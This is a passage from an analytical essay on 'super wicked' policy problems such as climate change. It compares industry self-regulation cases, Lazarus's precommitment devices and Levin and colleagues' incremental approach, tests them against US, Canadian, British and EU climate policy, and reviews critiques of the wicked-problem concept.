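INPO and DuPont, the two cases with better outcomes, meet all five conditions, and Boeing meets hardly any. This fits King and Lenox's conclusion, from comparing their own case with INPO, that industry codes need sanctions administered by "informed outsiders". But five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and five cases can cover at most five of them. Since INPO and DuPont both meet every condition, they cannot show which condition led to the better outcomes, or whether four would have been enough.

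The conditions also depend on one another. The threat of law gave DuPont a reason to look for a substitute, and progress on substitutes made a stricter law easier to pass. Substitutes can also help in different ways. DuPont could sell its substitute, while Taylor and Wolak point out that other ways of generating electricity make it believable that the public would close every nuclear plant after an accident. They suggest that banks have less reason than nuclear operators to restrain one another, because nobody can close the whole financial system.

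Shared losses do little to deter carelessness if too many firms share them, because each firm is then like Hardin's herder. Lenox (2004) emphasises this problem in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Suppose carelessness saves a firm 1 and costs its industry 50, divided equally. If the 160 chemical firms in Responsible Care in 1996 shared the loss, the careless firm would lose about 0.3, less than it saved. If the 26 utilities that ran American reactors in 2010 shared it, the careless firm would lose about 1.9, more than it saved.

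Comparisons within a single case are better evidence than the table, because fewer other factors vary. Responsible Care covered both accidents and pollution at the same firms, and if it helped at all, it seems to have helped where the firms themselves gained from the improvement. When it later added outside auditors and little else changed, results did not improve. These findings suggest that independent checking does little unless someone measures the harm itself and the firm loses something when the result is bad. I put much less weight on any more exact rule, such as a minimum number of conditions.

 

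The choice of cases may make self-regulation look worse than it is. Suppose that 70 of 100 industry programmes work and 30 fail. If half of the failures end in a disaster or scandal that someone investigates, but researchers study only one success in twenty, the literature will cover 15 failures and three or four successes. About four-fifths of the known cases would be failures, although most programmes worked. Nash also found, in comparing trade association codes, that associations tend to write them only in industries the public already distrusts, so the existing programmes have the hardest problems to solve.

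Submarine safety in the American navy is one of the lesser-known successes. From 1915 to 1963 the navy lost a submarine about every three years to causes other than combat. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the navy set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE, and it has not lost a certified submarine since. The navy both builds the submarines and enforces their safety rules, but it divides this work among separate offices. The managers responsible for cost and schedule may choose only among designs that a technical office has approved, and a third office audits the result.

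## Two proposals for binding future decision-makers, and how they fared

Precommitment can help a smoker keep her resolution to quit, and it might also help a government that keeps postponing what it plans to do. In *The Super Wicked Problem of Donald Trump*, Lazarus (2020) looks back on his 2009 attempt to build precommitment into a climate law. Levin and colleagues recommended starting with small policies whose beneficiaries would defend and extend them, rather than with a single large law. Governments have since adopted and repealed enough climate policy to test both ideas.

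### Hard to weaken and easy to strengthen

Congress tends to pass major environmental laws in short bursts of public attention. Lazarus expected such a burst in 2009 and worried that opponents could later undo the law piece by piece while few people were watching. He proposed asymmetric precommitment, which means writing a law that is hard, but never impossible, for later politicians to weaken, and easy for them to strengthen if the evidence gets worse. He called the two kinds of provision "chutes" and "ladders", after the children's board game.

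He tried to use politicians' existing incentives, including some he disliked, rather than ask politicians to become more far-sighted. For example, a climate law that raises revenue can pay it to groups that will then fight to keep the law. He also wanted to fund regulators from the fees they collect, much as the Federal Reserve funds itself, because congressional committees often use the annual budget to stop an agency from enforcing rules that influential businesses oppose.

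Most of his devices concerned the executive branch, where officials write the detailed rules. He recommended long, staggered terms for some of these officials and professional qualifications for some posts. Suppose a board has five members who serve ten years, with one term ending every two years. A president then fills only two of the five seats in a four-year term, which is not enough to control the board.

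Officials would also have to consult the parts of government that consider the climate over the longer term. They could reject the advice, but it would go on the record, and a judge reviewing the decision could ask why they had ignored it. Lazarus wanted similar rights to participate for people whose interests officials might otherwise overlook.

His toughest device was the "hammer", a strict limit that takes effect automatically if the government fails to act or if independent scientists make a particular finding. Suppose an agency is drafting a rule that will cost a company 10 a year. Without a hammer, each year of delay saves the company 10, so it will find reasons for further study. If a limit costing 25 a year applies until the agency finishes, each year of delay costs the company 15 more than the rule would, so it will want the rule as soon as possible. Congress used this method in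 1984, when it amended the hazardous-waste law to ban companies from burying many kinds of untreated waste unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set treatment standards by fixed dates.

State governments had passed many of the boldest American climate laws, but federal law can override state law, a power called preemption. Lazarus would have limited preemption so that states could still go further than the federal government. He accepted that manufacturers sometimes need one national standard, or at most a few, but he wanted to attach conditions. For instance, a statute might let the federal standard displace state rules only as long as the federal agency met its deadlines.

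### Should the present bind later voters?

An obvious objection is that binding future decision-makers is undemocratic, because today's majority would be imposing its preferences on tomorrow's. Lazarus replied that later voters could still change the law, only with more effort, and that doing nothing would restrict them far more. No law passed in 2060 can undo the carbon dioxide emissions of earlier generations.

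This is a good answer, though an incomplete one. It makes sense to err toward strict limits, because a limit that is too strict wastes some money each year until society relaxes it, while one that is too loose allows damage that nobody can undo.

But a policy can be both hard to change and bad for the climate. Since 2005 American law has required fuel suppliers to blend ethanol into petrol, and the farmers who grow maize for it have defended the requirement against every attempt to end it. Tyler Lark and colleagues estimated in 2022 that American maize ethanol was probably at least 24 per cent more carbon-intensive than petrol, once they counted the emissions from ploughing up land to grow the maize. The ethanol industry and some government scientists dispute the figure. If Lark is right, precommitment has kept a mistake in place for two decades, so the asymmetry should favour lower emissions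 rather than any particular way of achieving them.

Precommitment also has a legal limit in the United States. Congress cannot bind a later Congress, so a majority can repeal any statute, even one with hammers and staggered terms. These devices mainly protect a law from presidents, agencies and inattention.

### Starting small and reasoning forward

Levin and colleagues named Lazarus among the scholars whose "big bang" approach they rejected. They argued that a law requiring everybody to change at once will usually fail to win enough support. If it does pass, the shock may wreck compliance however well the law is designed, and its drafters seldom plan for it to become stricter over time. This last criticism hardly applies to Lazarus, whose ladders were meant for that purpose, but the warning about support turned out to be fair.

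They drew on a classification that separates the size of a policy change from whether it lasts. A large change may be permanent, or it may be "faux paradigmatic", their term for an apparent transformation that is reversed when the other party wins an election. Small changes may cancel one another out, or they may add up in one direction, which is called progressive incrementalism. They thought scholars had neglected this last pattern because the final step attracts all the attention. *Beyond Wickedness* (Gilligan and Vandenbergh, 2020) also favours small steps, but draws on an older theory of "muddling through".

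Levin and colleagues proposed a method for finding promising small steps, which they called applied forward reasoning. They would take the goal from the science, then look for a policy that a government could adopt now and that might plausibly set off a chain of events leading there. An economist would normally compare several policies against one goal, such as efficiency, and estimate the effect of each from past data. Levin and colleagues objected that people respond to a policy in ways that change the conditions it was designed for, so the estimates will be more precise than accurate. The model they suggested is evolutionary biology, which can explain how a trait might spread without predicting which species will exist in a million years.

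The method can lead an analyst to unexpected policies, such as property tax. American schools depend heavily on local property taxes, so families who want a well-funded school often move to a rich suburb and drive to work. Someone comparing fuel taxes would never notice this. Levin and colleagues suggest that a small property tax change favouring families with short commutes might help, though not by itself, since it would do little about families who have already moved. They also point out that officials can change the details of a policy, such as a speed limit or a building code, much more easily than its overall aims, and that these changes can still have large effects later.

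They ask three diagnostic questions about any proposed policy:

1. What would make it hard to reverse straight away? (Stickiness.)
2. What would make the people it covers support it more over time? (Entrenchment.)
3. What would bring in people it does not yet cover? (Expansion.)

"Overcoming the Tragedy of Super Wicked Problems" treats immediate stickiness as useful for buying time but not essential. It treats entrenchment and expansion as indispensable, because a popular policy confined to one small group cannot solve a global problem.

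Four processes, all forms of path dependence, can produce these results. The textbook example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economist Paul David used in 1985 to explain how an early choice can outlast the reasons for it.

| Process | What happens | On the keyboard | Question it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Reversal is costly from the start | A manufacturer has paid for a factory that makes QWERTY machines | Stickiness |
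| Self-reinforcement | The cost of reversal rises over time | More and more typists would have to retrain | Entrenchment |
| Increasing returns | The benefits grow over time | A larger market makes each manufacturer's business more profitable | Entrenchment, expansion |
| Positive feedback | Newcomers join, and strengthen the original members' support | Each new firm and typist makes the layout more useful to the rest | Entrenchment, expansion |

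Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis showed in 1990 that the evidence for a keyboard better than QWERTY was poor, so QWERTY may have survived partly because it was good enough. This does not refute path dependence, but a choice can last without people being locked into it.

### How a tax exemption built American private insurance

Levin and colleagues' main case is American health insurance. In the 1930s, hospitals began to sell plans that covered hospital care in return for a small regular payment. These plans became Blue Cross, and the authorities exempted them from tax. The exemption was a minor technical decision, but anyone who later wanted to remove it would have had to take a popular benefit away from people who already had it.

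Employers, hospitals and doctors then learned to work with private insurance, and colleges trained accountants and administrators to run it. This saved insurers the cost of training staff and created jobs that depended on private insurance. Workers without insurance saw what their insured neighbours received and asked for it too. Membership of Blue Cross plans rose from 600,000 in 1937 to around 6 million in 1940 and over 15 million in 1945. Politicians' sense of what was normal eventually changed as well, and conservatives in Congress came to prefer private insurance even though the government had to help pay for it. Nobody in the 1930s had planned to prevent universal public insurance, but each year of growth in private insurance made it harder to introduce.

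The membership figures fit this account less closely than they first seem to. Membership grew by a factor of ten in the first three years and by a factor of two and a half in the next five, but the plans gained about 1.8 million members a year in both periods. If benefits to newcomers had been growing strongly, one might expect the annual gain to rise. A sales force of constant size could also have produced this steady growth.

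The tax exemption does not explain all of the growth after 1942. That year, during the war, the federal government restricted wage increases but let employers offer insurance, so companies competed for scarce workers by insuring them. The exemption may have made Blue Cross the obvious insurance to offer.

A more important difference from climate policy is that the exemption gave its beneficiaries something at once and spread the cost thinly over taxpayers who barely noticed. Stigler thought legislators found this arrangement easiest to maintain. Levin and colleagues recognise that a carbon tax instead imposes visible costs on particular people and spreads the benefit across the world. Advocates of climate policy therefore have to create grateful beneficiaries deliberately, with subsidies, tax cuts or jobs. Levin and colleagues suggest, for example, opening schools that train people to install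 solar panels, because the graduates would have a personal interest in solar power.

### Do the questions reach the second feature?

Levin and colleagues link their first two questions to irrational discounting, since a policy with committed supporters is more likely to survive when its costs arrive. They link the third to the lack of a central authority. They test every proposal against the deadline, because a chain of events that takes sixty years is no use if the problem must be solved in twenty. They link none of the questions to the fact that those who cause the problem also try to solve it.

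They come closest in a passage on social norms, where they write that norms respond to this feature because norms tend to spread, as the rejection of slavery did. A norm against unnecessary flights might restrain a campaigner who also flies. But they concede in the same passage that such changes can take decades or centuries, which is hard to reconcile with a deadline.

The questions help with the commuter who may not keep a resolution, since entrenchment is another way of holding a society to its plan. They don't help in the same way with a company that supplies the hazard, because coalition-building may give it a role in the policy. In 1996 the oil company BP left a business lobby that opposed climate policy. It worked with the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, on an emissions-trading scheme within the company, and together with Shell it promoted such schemes in the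 UN negotiations, in Britain and in the EU. This gave the companies a say in the rules and a chance to earn credit for cuts they had already made. Both companies also lobbied the British government against EU rules that would have counted fuel from Canada's oil sands as dirtier than ordinary petrol.

Levin and colleagues describe this as a problem of expansion, because the companies would defend the policy they had but oppose one that threatened their main business. In the factory example, a firm that has installed the filter may join the Baptists in defending a filter rule, then use its say in policymaking to block a rule that halves production. Until then, the filter rule would score full marks on the three questions. An analyst could guard against this by also asking whether the policy's supporters will gain or lose from the next, stricter step.

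### The climate bill that did not pass

Lazarus had good reason for his optimism. When he wrote his first draft, in February 2008, the leading candidates of both parties wanted a major climate law. He stated flatly that Congress would pass one and described a celebratory signing at the White House. After the financial crash that September, he wrote only that he expected a law to pass, and he deleted the ceremony.

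The House of Representatives passed a bill in June 2009, by 219 votes to 212. Forty-four Democrats voted against it and eight Republicans voted for it. If four of those Republicans had changed sides, the bill would have failed. In the Senate, where the minority can block most bills unless sixty of the hundred senators vote to proceed, supporters needed a prominent Republican. John McCain had championed such legislation for years but dropped it early in 2009 when a right-wing rival threatened his seat.

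Democrats then spent more than a year bargaining with Lindsey Graham of South Carolina. They offered him loan guarantees for nuclear power, more offshore drilling and finally billions of dollars for highways, although more road traffic would have raised emissions. Opponents accused him of supporting a petrol tax, and he withdrew in April 2010. A BP oil rig had just exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, a few weeks after President Obama had opened new waters to drilling to win the industry over. Joe Manchin, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in West Virginia that autumn, ran a campaign advertisement in which he fired a rifle at a copy of the climate bill. The Democrats lost 63 seats in the House, mostly for other reasons, and Obama stopped talking about the climate for most of the next two years.

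Lazarus concluded that he had underestimated the opponents, whom he had expected to attack the law after it passed, not before. They drew their arguments from the features that make climate change super wicked. The bill's costs would be immediate and local, while its benefits would come later and largely to other countries, whose emissions might cancel them out. His devices could protect a law from people who regretted it, but could not create a majority among people who had never wanted it. This fits his reading of the second feature, that those best placed to act have the least incentive to do so.

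The defeat supports the warning about "big bang" laws, but it doesn't fully support the alternative. The senators who sought Graham's support were building a coalition out of short-term interests, much as Levin and colleagues recommend, and most of what they offered would have benefited people who sell or burn fuel. They had to keep offering more, and they lost his support anyway.

### Rules that were hard to repeal, until they weren't

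After 2010 Obama relied on powers that earlier laws had given the EPA. In 2009 the agency had formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" obliged the EPA to limit emissions from new cars, and the agency's later rules for power stations also depended on the finding.

Lazarus admitted that in 2009 he had also neglected how durable such rules could be. To cancel a major rule, an American agency has to publish a proposal, answer comments and justify the change, and courts will reject a poor justification. The Clean Power Plan, Obama's rule for existing power stations, ran to 1,560 pages and had drawn 4.3 million comments. In the first Trump administration, officials often skipped these steps and lost in court. Within a few weeks in the spring of 2019, three federal judges ruled against them over methane from landfills, drilling in the Arctic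 and coal mining on public land.

He also noticed that companies lose interest in repeal once they have paid to comply. Suppose a rule requires a power station to install equipment that costs 100 to build and 5 a year to run. Before construction, repeal would save the owner both costs. Afterwards it would save only the 5 a year, and may help a rival that never built the equipment. When the administration moved to weaken limits on mercury from coal-fired power stations, an official at American Electric Power, a large utility that had already made the investment, asked it to "let sleeping dogs lie". In 2025 the second Trump administration set out to remove the tighter mercury limits that President Biden had added, but not the original ones, as this argument would predict.

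Later events have undermined other examples. The Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan in 2016, before it took effect, and ruled in 2022 that the EPA had lacked the authority to issue it. American power stations still met the plan's target, a 32 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 levels, about a decade early, largely because cheap gas and then wind and solar displaced coal. The plan may have influenced some investors, but the rule itself cannot have caused the cut.

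Lazarus was most confident about the endangerment finding. He wrote that nobody could seriously question the science behind it, so an administration would struggle to build a record against it that could survive in court. The EPA proposed to rescind the finding in July 2025 and did so in February 2026, together with all federal greenhouse-gas limits for cars and lorries. It had challenged the science in its proposal, but it based its final decision on the legal argument that Congress had never authorised it to regulate vehicles because of global climate change. The scientific record offered little protection against that argument, which did not depend on the science. Health and environmental groups sued within a week.

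If the courts accept the argument, a future president could not restore the limits just by redoing the scientific work, and would need a new law from Congress. That would also be precommitment, but in favour of higher emissions. The repeal could also hurt some of the companies it was supposed to help, by weakening their defence against lawsuits. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked a suit against large power companies, ruling that Congress had left their emissions to the EPA, and that defence is weaker if the EPA has no authority over them.

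Two more of Lazarus's devices depend on the courts. One is asymmetric preemption. The Clean Air Act, for example, has long let California set its own car standards, provided they are at least as strict overall as the federal ones. In June 2025 Congress and the president cancelled the permission for several of those standards, and California went to court. The other device is staggered terms, which do not insulate officials if the president can dismiss them. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of two independent boards while their lawsuits continued, although the law protected their terms.

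### British Columbia's carbon tax

British Columbia introduced a carbon tax in July 2008, and Levin and colleagues used it to illustrate how a policy can build its own support. The tax began at 10 Canadian dollars a tonne and rose by 5 dollars a year. The government returned the revenue through income tax cuts for people and businesses, and shared some with municipalities and school boards that promised to become carbon neutral. Levin and colleagues expected these bodies to defend the tax because they would lose money if it ended. They also thought the government should have explained the tax cuts better.

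For some years the tax looked like a success. The opposition New Democratic Party promised to abolish it in the 2009 election and lost. Brian Murray and Nicholas Rivers concluded in a 2015 review of the research that the tax had cut emissions to 5 to 15 per cent below what they would otherwise have been, with little effect on the economy as a whole. The tax had stopped rising in 2012, at 30 dollars, but the New Democrats resumed the increases after taking office in 2017, and by April 2024 it was 80 dollars.

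The same party, the New Democrats, abolished the tax for consumers on 1 April 2025. By then a federal law required every province to have a carbon price, and the premier, David Eby, had promised during a close election campaign to scrap the consumer tax if that requirement was lifted. Mark Carney lifted the requirement on his first day as prime minister in March, and British Columbia ended its consumer tax within three weeks. Large industrial emitters still pay a carbon price under a separate system.

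Most of the arrangements Levin and colleagues had praised were gone by that time. The New Democrats had stopped returning all the revenue through tax cuts, and in 2021 the province ended the grants that refunded the tax to municipalities. Even the original tax cuts gave people little reason to defend the tax, because a benefit protects a policy only if ending the policy also ends the benefit, and abolishing the tax did not bring back the old income-tax rates.

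A fuel tax also doesn't become a sunk cost the way equipment at a power station does. At 80 dollars a tonne, it added about 17.6 cents to a litre of petrol, or nearly 9 dollars to a 50-litre tank. After repeal, a driver who kept the same car would save that amount with each full tank. The annual increases were meant to strengthen the policy, but they also gave its opponents a new occasion to attack it each April.

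Better communication might not have saved Canada's carbon price. The federal government returned its own carbon revenue to households through regular rebates, and most households received more than they paid directly. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues found in 2022 that many Canadians underestimated their rebates, and that telling them the true amount did little to increase support.

Carbon pricing has had widely varying results in other countries. Australia's carbon price lasted only from 2012 to 2014. Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991 and has raised the rate to more than 100 euros a tonne. British Columbia's tax survived for nearly seventeen years and a change of governing party, a respectable run for ordinary legislation. But although it was an example of progressive incrementalism, it ended in a single spring. Small steps may make a policy easier to introduce without making it harder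 to repeal.

### American tax credits and who kept them

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 was the large American climate law that Lazarus had expected thirteen years earlier. It used tax credits rather than a carbon price to promote clean electricity, electric cars, batteries and the factories that make them. Some of its provisions look like his ladders. The main electricity credits would run until 2032 or until emissions from American power stations had fallen to a quarter of their 2022 level, whichever came later.

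The law also followed the advice about beneficiaries. Most of the new factories went to districts that elected Republicans, none of whom had voted for it. In March 2025, 21 Republican members of the House signed a letter asking their colleagues to protect the energy credits, but in July nearly all of them voted for the budget law that cut the credits. The credit for buying an electric car ended on 30 September, and the credit for household solar panels ended on 31 December. To qualify for their credits, wind and solar farms had to begin construction by 4 July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027.

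Levin and colleagues had argued that the American separation of powers makes a law hard to reverse once it has passed. But when a party uses an easier procedure to pass a law, its successors can use the same procedure to reverse it. Congress used a special budget procedure for both the 2022 law and the 2025 one, and each time the Senate tied 50 to 50 and the vice-president cast the deciding vote.

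The repeal shows how opponents can divide a coalition by accommodating only the beneficiaries who have organised. Congress let developers keep credits they had already claimed and gave those with projects nearly ready time to begin. The remaining losers were mainly people who might have built or bought something later, many of whom did not yet know they would want to.

It also kept the credits for grid batteries, nuclear power and geothermal energy for several more years, preserving much of the original law. The credit for capturing carbon dioxide survived too, and became more generous for companies that pump the gas underground to force out more oil. Carbon capture is energy policy's closest equivalent to the factory's filter, because it lets the activity continue. The credit for cars that use no petrol ended in less than three months. A coalition that includes the makers of a hazard is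 likely to protect the remedies they can sell, though one law is thin evidence for a general pattern, and nuclear power doesn't benefit oil companies.

### Why the British and European policies lasted

The British Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 with only a handful of votes against. The Act set a target to cut emissions by 80 per cent from their 1990 level by 2050, and required governments to set five-year "carbon budgets" about twelve years in advance. It also created an independent committee to advise on the budgets and report on progress. A minister who wants to change the 2050 target must first get the committee's advice, and must point to new developments in science or in international law or policy.

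Levin and colleagues had noted that policy is easier to reverse in Britain than in the United States, because a simple majority can repeal almost anything. Yet the Act outlasted the Labour government that wrote it and fourteen years under Conservative prime ministers. One of them, Theresa May, strengthened the target to net zero in 2019. The country met its first three carbon budgets, helped by the recession and the decline of coal, and has roughly halved its emissions since 1990. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting later budgets did not satisfy the Act.

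The Act's independent committee, compulsory reports and role for judges all resemble devices on Lazarus's list, but they operated under an agreement between the parties that America never had. The Act also required very little of voters at first, because it set distant targets and left the unpopular choices to later governments. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it. Its procedures may slow a minister who opposes it, but they could not stop a majority in Parliament from repealing it.

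The EU's carbon market is closer to what Levin and colleagues had in mind. It opened in 2005 with a limit on emissions from power stations and heavy industry, which received most of their tradable permits for free. The limit was so loose that permits became almost worthless in 2007, and in 2013 they cost less than 5 euros a tonne. The EU then withheld surplus permits, tightened the limit and sold more permits instead of giving them away. The price passed 100 euros for the first time in February 2023. By 2024, the power stations and factories in the scheme emitted about half as much as in 2005.

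Subsidies for renewable energy and the financial crisis caused part of that fall. But Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the market had prevented more than a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2008 and 2016, a period when its critics considered the price far too low to matter. Companies may have cut emissions because they expected a high price later, which is how precommitment is meant to work.

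The voting rules help explain how the market began and why it survived. The European Commission failed to get a carbon tax passed in the 1990s because EU countries must agree unanimously on taxes. Creating a market required only a large majority of countries. Ending it would require a proposal from the Commission, another large majority and the consent of the European Parliament, so a minority of countries can block its repeal. National treasuries also receive most of the money from permit sales, so most finance ministers would probably be reluctant to end it.

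Expansion has been harder. The EU agreed in 2023 to create a second market for fuel used in cars and buildings, but has since postponed it from 2027 to 2028. Buyers of that fuel would see the price directly, as drivers did in British Columbia. The first market also took thirteen years to develop a price that seriously affected investors. On the straight-line calculation for 1.5 °C, the whole world would have to reach zero emissions in just over half that time.

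### A fall in price that nobody can repeal

The most durable result of climate policy so far may be a set of prices. New solar farms produced electricity about 90 per cent more cheaply in 2023 than in 2010, and the price of battery packs has fallen by a similar proportion. Engineers summarise this kind of progress with a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total production doubles. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, the cost after *n* doublings is

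*C* = *C*₀ × 0.8^*n*,

where *C*₀ is the cost at the start. Ten doublings reduce it to about 11 per cent of that.

Each buyer therefore makes the product slightly cheaper for the next one, which is what Levin and colleagues mean by increasing returns and positive feedback. They cited Germany, which guaranteed a high price for wind power and so created an industry that supported further policy. California's early subsidies, by contrast, encouraged cheap, unreliable turbines and gave wind power a bad name, so the design of a subsidy matters as well as its size. Germany's law of 2000 guaranteed a high price for solar power for twenty years. German electricity customers paid for panels that were then very expensive, and manufacturers elsewhere, especially in China, built the factories to make them.

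In this history, the policy did far better at expansion than at entrenchment. Chinese competition bankrupted most of the German solar manufacturers, who had been among the policy's first beneficiaries. By Levin and colleagues' test, a policy that gains new supporters while losing its old ones is in trouble. Solar power still spread around the world, because once panels were cheap, people could buy them without belonging to a coalition that supported the policy.

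A hostile government can still obstruct cheap technology by taxing imported panels or refusing permits. In 2025 the Trump administration ordered work to stop on offshore wind farms already under construction, though courts later let several of them continue. But a government cannot restore the old cost of making a solar cell. Even with the credits ending, developers expected solar power and batteries to provide more than three-quarters of the capacity they added to the American grid in 2026, though some were hurrying to meet the July deadline.

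Cheap solar power also changes who supplies the remedy. BP was once one of the world's largest makers of solar panels. It closed the business in 2011, after falling prices had made it unprofitable, and left the industry to companies that did not sell oil.

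## Whether the category picks out a real class of problems

For super wicked problems, Levin and colleagues recommend setting aside cost-benefit analysis and looking for small policies that are hard to reverse. This advice is useful only if problems with the four features share something that other problems lack, and many policy scholars doubt that this is true even of ordinary wicked problems.

### Hardly any problem has all ten features

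*Are wicked problems really so wicked?* (2019), by Guy Peters and Matthew Tarpey, surveyed policy experts, who saw few policy problems, if any, as having all the attributes of a wicked problem. Peters and Tarpey concluded that the concept is a poor tool for strictly classifying problems, though its separate attributes can still help someone understand one. An earlier pilot had asked experts on government to rate environmental and social problems. Both kinds scored around 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, although climate change is the standard example of a wicked problem. But the pilot asked about environmental problems in general, most of which are easier than climate change.

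A list of ten conditions is hard to satisfy whatever the conditions are. If a difficult problem had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each one independently, it would have an 11 per cent chance of meeting all ten. The conditions overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but the length of the list still partly explains the survey result.

This is a difficulty for super wicked problems because Lazarus presented the new features as additions to the original ten, and if hardly any problem has all ten, hardly any can have all fourteen. The best reply is to drop the original ten. Auld and colleagues come close to doing so when they contrast Rittel and Webber's list, which critics found too broad, with their own four features, which they say pick out a narrow range of especially pernicious problems.

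The two lists also don't match well. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no stopping rule, but people can say that time is running out only if they have some idea of what failure would be. As Levin and colleagues describe it, climate change has a fairly clear formulation, which is to keep warming below a limit. It also has something close to a stopping rule, since carbon dioxide would stop causing further warming roughly when net emissions reached zero.

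Writers have also begun to use the newer label more loosely. In *Position*, a paper on how AI research could serve environmental goals, Pérez-Ortiz (2026) explains "super-wicked" in terms of high stakes, possible irreversibility, growing feedbacks, uncertainty and time pressure, but leaves out who causes the problem and who has authority over it.

### A matter of degree

Other critics think wickedness comes in degrees. In *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2017), Alford and Head propose matching the type of collaboration to the type of problem, and judging governments by whether they make progress on it rather than whether they solve it. In *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*, Joshua Newman and Brian Head examine climate change, genetically modified food and fracking, and argue that even largely technical problems can have wicked tendencies. Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe reject the concept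 altogether in *Problematizing ‘wickedness’* (2019). They argue that policy scholars already had better ways to describe public problems before 1973, and prefer to call problems more or less problematic.

In June 2026 Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco proposed replacing the label with two scales, according to *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026), a summary by ANZSOG, a school of government in Australia and New Zealand. One scale measures how complex the system is, and the other how far the people involved differ in values, knowledge and power. During the pandemic, delivering food to vulnerable people scored low on both. Allocating hospital beds needed sophisticated modelling but provoked little disagreement, while rules on working from home were simple but contentious. Protecting mental health scored high on both. A government that knows which score is high can decide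 whether it needs better analysis or more public trust.

A single label can hide that choice. In *Coping, taming or solving* (2017), Falk Daviter points out that many writers call wicked problems unsolvable and then recommend sweeping reforms that make sense only as attempts to solve them. Some want to centralise government, and others want to include everyone in the decision. Daviter cites studies in which each approach went wrong. After the September 11 attacks, the United States moved much of its crisis administration into one department, which focused on terrorism and left the country less prepared for other emergencies. Sweden gave local groups more say over wildlife management, and the quality of discussion got worse.

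These are good reasons to measure problems more finely, but they don't rule out a distinct class. The four features of a super wicked problem are also matters of degree, and we can measure them with numbers like those in the earlier examples, such as the years left in a carbon budget or the share of the harm that a firm bears. Behaviour can still change abruptly as those numbers change. The factory owner switches from the filter to halving production once the firm's share of the harm passes 0.5, and a treaty that five countries would gladly sign may need nine members to survive.

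A useful class could therefore begin at the point where ordinary remedies stop working. Levin and colleagues do not define that point, so two analysts could agree on every fact about a problem and still disagree about whether it is super wicked. Lazo, Kerstens and Greco's scales don't settle this either, because neither directly measures how much time is left or whether the people designing the policy also produce the harm.

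### Muddling through towards a fixed goal

Officials who hear that a problem has no solution may decide that trying is pointless. Gilligan and Vandenbergh regard the idea of a wicked problem as a rhetorical device that was valuable in the early 1970s, when experts were overconfident, but is now unhelpful and possibly counterproductive for climate policy. They credit Lazarus with improving the idea by stressing urgency, but they would rather rely on the political scientist Charles Lindblom's 1959 article "The Science of 'Muddling Through'".

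Lindblom considered how an official should deal with inflation. In theory, the official could rank every relevant value, list every possible policy and calculate which one served those values best. Lindblom thought nobody could do this, and recommended comparing a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, trying the best of them and then reassessing. People can agree on a policy without first agreeing on goals. American liberals and conservatives both voted to extend old-age insurance, the liberals to strengthen welfare and the conservatives to reduce unions' demands for private pensions.

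Progressive incrementalism also proceeds by small steps, so it is easy to confuse with Lindblom's approach. Lindblom's official discovers the goal along the way and relies on being able to correct mistakes, whereas Levin and colleagues take the goal from climate science and want each step to be hard to undo.

Whether small steps are enough depends on the goal. Suppose the world cuts its emissions by the same proportion *r* every year. If emissions start at *E*, the total from then on is

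*E* + *E*(1 − *r*) + *E*(1 − *r*)² + … = *E*/*r*.

Staying within a carbon budget *B* requires an annual cut of at least *E*/*B*. With the budgets and emissions used earlier, that is about 4 per cent a year for 2 °C, 8 per cent for 1.7 °C and 29 per cent for 1.5 °C. Even a 4 per cent cut would lower emissions by about 1.8 billion tonnes in the first year, nearly as much as fossil emissions fell during the 2020 lockdowns. There is no reason to expect muddling through without a target to produce cuts that large, and cuts that are too small do damage that later correction cannot undo.

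Lindblom's method works better when a policy turns out to be wrong. It would have given the American government a reason to reconsider its ethanol requirement, which has lasted because its beneficiaries defend it. Gilligan and Vandenbergh's approach is good for choosing the next measure, but it needs something like Levin and colleagues' fixed goal to determine how many measures are enough. A scholar can call a problem super wicked without concluding that it is hopeless; Levin and colleagues, for example, put "overcoming" in their title.

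### An outdated picture of science

In *The wicked, wicked problems*, published by Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, the philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos object to what Rittel and Webber meant by "tame". In their view, Rittel and Webber mistook a simplified version of 1960s engineering for science as a whole. Natural scientists also work on problems that are hard to define and test. One is estimating climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Researchers' modelling choices affect the estimate, which then affects what governments think they owe future generations.

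Arrhenius and Roussos also think that Rittel and Webber underestimated social science. They mention Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, who shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for field experiments on reducing poverty. Another of Duflo's experiments is directly relevant to the second feature. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo and three colleagues randomly selected some factories for a different system, in which auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random checks. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

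Rittel and Webber wrote that the search for a scientific basis for social policy was "bound to fail". The Gujarat experiment shows that part of that search can succeed. A defender could fairly answer that they were writing about planners, who hoped to calculate the best policy, and that an experiment cannot determine how much clean air is worth, but their claim was broader than that.

The criticism is less of a problem for the concept of super wicked problems, because none of the four features depends on a contrast with tame science. But it does weaken Levin and colleagues' case against estimating policies' effects from data. Perhaps no experiment could test the whole chain of events from a small policy to a transformed economy, but an analyst can test single links in the chain before relying on them.

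### What COVID-19 shows about each feature

If the four features define a class of problems, they should fit more than the problem they came from. Auld and colleagues say they derived the features from climate change, so climate change was bound to fit. Their own first serious test of the features was COVID-19.

Governments certainly had little time to act. If infections double every three days until a government imposes restrictions, and then halve every twelve, waiting twelve days allows four doublings, which take forty-eight days of restrictions to reverse. Each day of delay therefore adds four days of restrictions. But unlike carbon dioxide levels, infections fall quickly once people stop adding new ones. Even a country that acted too late to prevent many deaths could still bring the epidemic under control.

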